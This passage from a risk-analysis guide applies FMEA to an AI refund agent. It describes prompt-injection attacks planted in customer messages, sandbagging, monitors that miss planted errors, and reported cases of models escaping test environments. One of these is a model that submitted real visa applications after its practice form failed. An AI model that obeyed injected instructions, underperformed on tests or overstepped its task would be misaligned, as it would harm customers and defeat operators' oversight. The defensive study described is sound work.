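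If a risk must be measurable to make the main list, a severe risk could be left off because nobody has invented a test for it. OpenAI partly addressed this with a second list, "Research Categories", for risks it would develop better ways to describe and measure. One was sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI later took a different approach to harmful manipulation, such as the use of AI to interfere in elections. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the assessment of this risk as exploratory but keeps the risk in scope and relies mainly on monitoring after release. The second approach suits the retailer better. If it had no good test for F5, it could still let customers appeal to a person and track who wins.

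Reid and colleagues showed which arrangements of agents are exposed to each of their six multi-agent failure modes. Only one, errors that spread and build up, applies to an arrangement equivalent to a single agent. The retailer can therefore quickly rule out most of the list, though Reid and colleagues didn't intend it to be complete.

The closest comparison is Srivastava, which describes invented refund systems with three levels of authority. One recommends refunds to staff, one pays after a person approves each case, and one pays by itself up to a limit. The last may run only in shadow mode, where it makes decisions but no money moves. A shadow run can't show whether the system saves money, so it has no value for that decision. Srivastava funds it anyway because it reveals the error rate, which the next decision about risk depends on.

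| Source | What it selected | Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Where are my instruments?* | Hazards in delivering surgical trays | High score or high severity | Ignores how much is already known |
| NEA | Topics for nuclear safety research | Important and uncertain | Doesn't compare the value of a study with its cost |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Three capability areas | Five criteria, including measurability | Unmeasured risks get a lower status |
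| Reid and colleagues | Six failure modes of agent groups | Relevance to the type of system | Leaves out severity |
| Srivastava | Trials of AI systems | Value of the information, within limits on risk | Tested only on invented cases |

Organisations seldom study the failure modes they leave out, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether these choices were right. They could at least explain their exclusions, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for documenting why they had excluded certain risks. The retailer needs only one sentence to explain each mode it excludes.

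### How selection goes wrong

Teams tend to study what they can easily measure. Touzet and colleagues observe that published work on AI risk quantifies risks based more on the available measurements than on clear priorities. Outside auditors can make this worse. Ziosi and colleagues cite research suggesting that letting a developer choose and pay its own auditor can favour fast, quantitative methods over slower investigations of how a system affects people. At the retailer, anyone can count double payments (F4) with a simple search of the accounts, while studying F5 requires specially written claims. A team that chose failure modes by ease of measurement would study F4 thoroughly and never start on F5.

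News coverage also distorts the choice. After reading about the trading bot that reportedly obeyed a message in Morse code, the retailer's managers might want a whole study of coded messages. The report is a good reason to add one coded attack to the F3 tests, but not to move F3 above F5, because it provides no evidence of how often customers attack this agent. The team can check for this distortion by asking whether it would have chosen the same study a week before the story appeared.

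The number of papers is no better a guide. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared benchmark questions with the main risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Harmful manipulation received 88.2% of the coverage, almost entirely because questions about hallucination and bias counted towards it. Cyberattacks received 0.8% and loss of control 0.4%. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found seven benchmarks that mainly test the memory and stored state of agents, but none that tests failures spreading between agents in a live system. Researchers have good reasons to study problems that are easy to reproduce, but those reasons have little to do with what would hurt this retailer's customers.

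The most dangerous mistake is to drop a failure mode because nobody has evidence of it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster. If the launches had been independent trials with a constant risk, nine successes would not have ruled out a failure rate as high as 28%. The paper also notes that obvious bias in a language model is usually easy to find and train away, while subtler bias persists. F5 is a subtler bias, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the agent is fair.

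A fair objection is that this argument has no limit, since there is no evidence against thousands of imaginable failures and the retailer can't study them all. Casper and colleagues, writing about government regulation, answer it by favouring rules that produce evidence. The retailer could do the equivalent by running a quick check before a full study. Testing fifty pairs of claims would take a day or two and might reveal a large gap between the two kinds of English. If it didn't, the team would record how many pairs it had tried and still plan the larger test, because the possible harm is serious.

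Finally, the choice depends on who takes part in making it. Minelli and Baio (2015) complain in *Value of Information* that medical research priorities mostly come from expert consensus, which often lacks transparency and can give special interest groups too much influence. At the retailer, the finance department will argue for F4 and the security team for F3. F5 may have no advocate unless somebody invites customers who write in English as a second language, or at least the staff who handle their complaints.

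### The plan of a detailed study

The team should write a plan before it collects any data. The plan needs a question, a hypothesis about the mechanism, a test, a sample size and the decision that the result will inform. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to report AI evaluations, also includes the intended audience and the outcomes that would trigger specific actions. Here are the plans for the two studies:

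| | F3 | F5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How often does an instruction in a customer's message lead to a wrong payment? | Does the agent refuse valid claims more often in second-language or dictated English? |
| Mechanism hypothesis | The model takes text that imitates an internal notice as coming from the retailer | The model misreads the reason for the return, for example taking a faulty zip for normal wear |
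| Test | Read random past cases, then replay any wrong payment without the planted text | Submit the same claims in each kind of English to a copy of the agent |
| Sample size | 2,250 cases | 500 different claims in each version |
| Decision | Cancel the screening service if there are no such payments, otherwise keep it | If there is a gap, send the affected kinds of refusal to staff |

The F3 plan is cautious. Even if the true rate is only 0.01%, there is about a 20% chance of finding at least one wrong payment in 2,250 cases, and the retailer would then keep a service it doesn't need. It may prefer that mistake to dropping a service it does need, but it should decide so in advance. The reader also has to recognise planted instructions, so the team should add a few known attacks to the cases to see whether the reader finds them.

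For F5, a standard calculation gives about 425 claims per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 4% and 1%. The other 75 of the 500 claims allow for some that turn out to be invalid or ambiguous. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 2% against 1%, would take about 2,300 claims per version. The plan therefore has to state the smallest gap the retailer cares about. If the 500 claims show no clear difference, the team can't conclude that the agent treats both groups equally.

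Each hypothesis needs a result that would count against it. If the agent still makes the wrong payment after the team removes the planted text, the text wasn't necessary for the error and the team has to look for another cause. If the agent correctly identifies the broken zip in both versions but refuses only one of them, misreading doesn't explain F5. Staff review might still help those customers, but the team would have no good reason to add a step that rewrites their messages in clearer English.

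The plan also has to specify the conditions under which the decision will apply, including the number of cases. Srivastava shows why with an invented refund system in which 1% of actions are unsafe and each one that gets through costs $200. Reviewers can check 600 cases a day before payment and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see. In a trial with 300 cases a day, the expected loss is $219,000 a year even without reviewers, which is below the company's limit of $300,000. At 1,644 cases a day, the company has to stop about 75% of unsafe actions to stay within the limit, but the reviewers see only some of the cases and stop about 31% of unsafe actions. The company would have learned very little from a successful trial about whether its reviewers could handle the larger number of cases.

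The same caution applies to the screening service, because the F3 calculation is based on it stopping every wrong payment. If it stopped only 85% of them, the expected cost of using it would rise from $2,000 to about $3,140 a day. Buying it would still be right, but the retailer should measure the share it stops by planting attacks on a copy of the system.

Some of the data must be collected before the study begins. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about a system's failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. The retailer should check how long it keeps full traces and whether they include the passages that the policy search returned. It also has to save the customer's message whenever the screening service blocks a payment. Without those messages, the retailer couldn't tell whether a month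 with no wrong payments meant that nobody attacked the agent or that the service stopped every attack, so it wouldn't know whether it still needed the service.

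## Checking the analysis and keeping it current

Good studies of F3 and F5 won't help much if the register leaves out a worse failure, or if another team would have picked two different failures to study. Researchers tested FMEA for both problems in two English hospitals, and the results were poor enough that the retailer should plan its own checks.

### Two teams, one process

In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) split 14 hospital staff into two teams of seven. Both teams analysed how the hospitals use vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can damage a patient's kidneys or hearing if the dose is too high. Each team had at least one senior doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist, and met four times for 90 minutes. The same two facilitators ran the meetings, with the same ground rules and the same first and last steps of the process. Any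 differences between the two analyses therefore most likely came from the people on the teams.

The teams largely agreed on how the process works. Both mapped the prescribing, giving and monitoring of the drugs, one in eight main steps and the other in ten. They agreed much less on what could go wrong. Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists, or 34% of each. (Shebl's own figure is 17%, because she divides by the combined total of 100.) No shared failure received the same RPN from both teams:

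| Shared failure | RPN, team 1 | RPN, team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
| Drug is out of stock | 16 | 210 |
| Doctor prescribes the wrong dose | 80 | 160 |
| Nurse gives the dose at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Nobody checks the test results | 168 | 280 |

Team 2 scored nearly everything higher. More importantly, the two teams ranked the failures in different orders. Among the shared failures, team 1 gave its highest score to unchecked test results, while team 2 gave its highest to doses at the wrong time or rate. No failure appeared on both teams' lists of the five worst. If the hospital had required action on every RPN of 168 or more, team 1 would have had to address three failures and team 2 would have had to address 34. With a threshold of 200, team 1 would have had none.

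The members' jobs probably explain part of this. Team 1 included a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step. Team 2 had four pharmacists and included a pharmacy review twice. The teams also made different recommendations, 26 and 39 in total, with only nine on both lists.

This was one comparison of two teams, so 34% is not a general rate of agreement. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that scores also varied considerably between members of a team. The retailer can probably rely most on its list of functions, less on its list of failures, and least on the order of its scores.

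### Comparing the lists with real incidents

Two teams can disagree and still find most of the important failures between them. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked this against three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. Applying the prompt "not done" to the step of giving the drug would have identified it. This is a good reason to work through a grid of prompts rather than rely on discussion alone.

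The researchers also showed the results to staff who hadn't taken part. Only three of 56 commented, but one pointed out failures missing from the analysis, such as not checking for allergies.

The teams' scores did not match the incident reports well. The teams expected most of the failures to recur at least monthly, whereas the people who reported the incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams may have overestimated how often the failures recur, or staff may have under-reported them. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which a hospital's reporting system caught only about 6% of the adverse events that a systematic review of patient records found.

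It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI systems. Rismani and colleagues' study of an AI product compared techniques but did not compare teams. Tetteh and colleagues' tool for drafting STPA found more with some language models than with others, which suggests that the analyst matters there too, though those analysts were programs. A retailer's team has the advantage over the hospital teams that it can read complete traces of the agent's work, but the disadvantage that few of its members will have seen many agents fail.

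### Four checks for a reviewer

The reviewer should be somebody who didn't help write the register. All the figures for the retailer here are invented.

The easiest check is to trace some rows back to their evidence. Suppose the register has grown to 120 rows and the reviewer picks 20 at random. For F4a, in which the agent repeats a payment order after a lost confirmation, the register cites a test where 38 of 50 runs ended in two payments. The reviewer should be able to open all 50 runs and recount. For a published result, the reviewer checks that the source tested what the row describes, and that the row gives the model version and date. A guessed occurrence rating passes if it is labelled as a guess. Even if all 20 rows pass, as many as 15 of the 120 could still have bad evidence, by the same 95% standard as the rule of three. The reviewer should therefore also check every row behind an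 expensive decision, such as buying the screening service for F3.

Another check is to have an engineer outside the team plant ten faults in a copy of the agent, then see how many the team finds with its usual analysis. One fault might make the policy search skip a clause, and another might make the order lookup return yesterday's records. If the team finds six, the four it missed are more informative than the percentage, because its true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. If three of the missed faults involve the order lookup, the team knows where to look again. Faults from past incidents make a fairer test than invented ones, which may be too easy.

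**Having a second team repeat part of the work** gives an estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. If team 2's list is a fair sample of all the failures there are, then the share of it that team 1 also found is an estimate of how much team 1 found overall. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ failures on the two lists and *m* on both, the estimated total is:

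*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

For the hospital teams, this gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures. The teams listed 83 different ones between them, so about 64 would be missing from both lists. The true number could well be higher, because the formula assumes that every failure is equally easy to find, and obvious failures tend to be on both lists. It could be lower if the teams' different expertise led them to look in different places. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same failure, which was sometimes hard to decide because the teams described failures in different detail.

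Repeating the full analysis takes a lot of staff time. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, quotes an estimate by Shebl's group that a typical FMEA in health care takes 96 hours of it. The retailer could instead have a second team analyse only the Decide and Pay functions, without seeing the register. Suppose the first team had found 12 failures in those functions and the second found 10, with six on both lists. The estimated total would be 20, of which the teams would have found 16. Since a team's membership affects what it finds, the second team should include people missing from the first, such as someone from the warehouse.

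The last check takes longer, because it **compares later incidents with the register**. The reviewer saves a dated copy of the register, waits three months and then looks up each incident in that copy. Without the dated copy, somebody could add a row after an incident and count it as a success. The result might look like this:

| What the old register contained | Incidents | Next step |
|---|---|---|
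| The failure mode and its mechanism | 17 | Update the occurrence rating |
| The failure mode, but a different mechanism | 5 | Add a row for the new mechanism |
| Neither | 3 | Add the failure mode, and find out which prompt should have produced it |

The matching has to be strict, because a vague row such as "agent makes a wrong decision" would match almost any incident and make the register look complete. Rows that match no incident should stay in the register, because three months is too short for rare failures to appear.

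### Events that reopen the analysis

Shebl and colleagues warn that FMEA results in hospitals are usually short-lived, because guidelines and technology change and junior doctors move on. An AI agent can change faster than a hospital ward. Redoing the whole analysis after every change would be wasteful, though, since most events affect only some of the columns:

| Event | Columns to revisit | Example for the refund agent |
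|---|---|---|
| New model version | Mechanism, evidence, occurrence, detection | The new model may misreport clear errors (F6b) more or less often |
| New tool or permission | Function, failure mode, effect, safeguards, severity | The agent may now change delivery addresses, so an attacker could redirect parcels |
| New user group | Failure mode, effect, evidence, occurrence | The retailer opens in Canada, and some customers write in French |
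| An incident | Mechanism, safeguards, occurrence, detection | A customer, not the accounts department, reports a double payment |
| New published failure | Failure mode, mechanism, evidence | Researchers hide an instruction in a delivery note |

A new model version affects some rows more than others. If the payments tool refuses repeated orders, it will refuse them from any model, so F4 needs only a quick retest. F1 depends almost entirely on the model, so any count of invented rules from the old version is out of date. This is another reason to prefer safeguards outside the model where there is a choice.

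After every incident, the team should review the detection column, even when the failure mode was already in the register. In the table's example, the team gave F4 a low detection score because the accounts department was supposed to notice identical payments. If a customer noticed them first, that check may have stopped working.

A published failure deserves a more limited response. It can add a candidate failure mode or mechanism, but it shouldn't change an occurrence rating.

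Each event needs to be assigned to someone who will hear about it. The person who manages the supplier's contract will receive notices of new models, while the marketing department may be the first to know about a new group of customers. Some changes happen without notice. The retailer can catch many of these by giving a copy of the agent the same claims every week, such as the 500 written for the F5 study. If about five decisions normally differ from one week to the next and suddenly 40 do, something has changed.

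### How monitoring feeds the register

Weekly test claims are a simple form of monitoring. A company can also monitor the agent's real work continuously, but the results may be hard to interpret if the system still has basic faults. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be.

The researchers tested monitors on an early version of an AI auditing system, which compared a company's invoices, orders, bank statements and other records, and looked for bills that the company hadn't recorded. They generated records for 120 fictional companies. For 100 of these they made two sets, one clean and one with a single planted error, such as a wrong total or a mismatched date. The other 20 had only a clean set, which made 220 runs in total.

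The system had two known defects. It read every document as if it were an invoice, and the part that was supposed to compare documents received nothing to compare. The monitors looked for problems at three levels:

- **within a run**, for example a document with unusually poor results compared with the others in the same set
- **across runs**, for example a whole run that differed from the rest
- **in the structure**, for example documents that should have been processed but weren't

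For the first two levels, most monitors used a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a result and the average. They typically raised a finding when a result was more than two standard deviations away in the bad direction. Each monitor's findings then received a severity level adapted from FMEA and a US military safety standard, and the more severe ones went to people.

The monitors produced 10,453 findings and sent 243 to people, but gave no sign of the 100 planted errors that the system was supposed to find. They reacted in the same way to records with planted errors as to clean ones. Boston and colleagues present the smaller number of findings as a 43-fold reduction in review work, but 220 of the 243 came from a fault in the simulator, which counted hidden files as documents and so expected 20 per company when there were only 10.

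The explanation is convincing. One monitor produced 10,057 findings, about 46 per run, because the system misread every document that wasn't an invoice. It misread them with or without a planted error, so the planted errors made no visible difference. A defect that appeared only in some documents would probably have hidden fewer of them. The researchers conclude that companies should start monitoring early and repair basic defects before they expect to detect individual errors. The advice to monitor early has some support, since the monitors did point to the misread documents. But the researchers knew about the defects beforehand, and they tested one system with synthetic records and no data from real use. They didn't repair the defects and run the test again, so they haven't shown that the monitors would then find the errors.

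A finding that appears nearly the same number of times in every run suggests a fixed defect, while one whose count varies between runs suggests a variable cause. Boston and colleagues measure this variation with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.02 for the misread documents and 1.25 for the findings across runs. If the refund agent's monitor reported a missing final-sale clause in every case that involved a final-sale item, the retailer should repair the search before reading hundreds of traces. If the clause were missing only occasionally, someone would have to compare the traces to find out why.

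Monitoring is most useful to the register when each monitor belongs to a particular row:

| No. | What the retailer monitors | What it updates |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Rules in a weekly sample of replies that don't appear in the policy | Occurrence |
| F2 | Returned items that don't match the refunded order | Occurrence |
| F3 | Payments that the screening service blocks, with the customer's message | Occurrence, and evidence of new kinds of attack |
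| F4 | Second orders that the payments tool refuses | Evidence that the safeguard works |
| F5 | Refusal rates for the same claims in different kinds of English | Evidence, occurrence |
| F6 | Announcements that the software holds back because no payment exists | Mechanism, occurrence |

A finding that fits no row should go to a person, because it may be a new failure mode. The retailer also has to test the monitors. If the F2 monitor finds nothing for a month, either the agent has stopped refunding wrong orders or the warehouse has stopped sending its data. The retailer could tell which by adding one known mismatch to a copy of the data each week.

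### What official guidance asks for after a failure

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which gives guidance on agents that act outside their instructions. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. According to the guidance, they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

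*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a good example. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The State Department processed none of them.

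This definition is too narrow for the refund agent. It leaves out F3, because the agencies treat an action that results from an attacker's hidden instruction as instructed. Unauthorised payments can count, but one double payment of $140 is hardly significant. The retailer could instead record an incident whenever the agent breaks a requirement and the mistake reaches a customer or moves money. The agencies' idea of a near miss, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but didn't, is still worth keeping. For example, when the payments tool refuses a second order, nobody loses money, but the refusal shows that the agent is still sending repeated orders.

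The ten practices fall into five stages. Here is how the retailer might apply them if a hidden instruction made the agent give a stranger a customer's address:

| Stage | Practices | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls, and staff who are ready to respond | Limits the personal data that the agent can see, and rehearses a shutdown |
| Detect | Monitoring, and checks on the monitors | Searches replies for addresses that don't belong to the person writing |
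| Respond | Evidence, then mitigation and shutdown | Saves the trace and stops the agent from sending order details |
| Recover | Stronger containment before the agent resumes | Repeats the attack on a repaired copy |
| Report | Affected parties, government and the public | Tells the customer whose address the agent disclosed |

Rehearsals are particularly useful because they expose problems that don't show up on paper. The only two engineers who can switch off the agent work office hours, and a drill at nine in the evening would show within minutes why that is a problem. It would also show whether staff can save the evidence before a restart deletes it.

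The agencies also advise companies to decide in advance how serious different incidents are, to give outsiders a way to report them, and to work with independent auditors. Johnson adds that the agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems and want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. For a refund agent, the head of customer service would probably be senior enough.

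NIST's other recent document, IR 8621, covers more kinds of failure (attacks, misuse and malfunctions as well as unintended actions) but gives less direction. It reports on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. The retailer shouldn't wait for that clarification, because its contract with the model's supplier can already specify who must tell whom about an incident, how quickly, and who keeps which records.

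### Who has to report an incident

Slides from the same workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange to help developers, researchers, governments and others learn from each other. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body.

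Two US states have set deadlines for reporting safety incidents. Under California's SB 53, large developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours. There may also be a federal process. Hoefer reports that a White House task force has said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that an official is designing a way for them to do this.

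Neither state deadline applies to a company that only rents a model, whatever the company's size. These laws therefore don't require the retailer to report anything its refund agent does, and a wrong refund would be far too minor anyway. Its supplier may have to report incidents, but only critical ones.

Other laws may still apply to the retailer. For example, if the agent disclosed the address of a customer in the EU, the retailer would normally have 72 hours under data protection law to notify the regulator, unless the disclosure was unlikely to put anybody at risk. The register can help staff meet such deadlines if each row with a possible legal duty lists the authority, the time limit and the person who decides whether to report.
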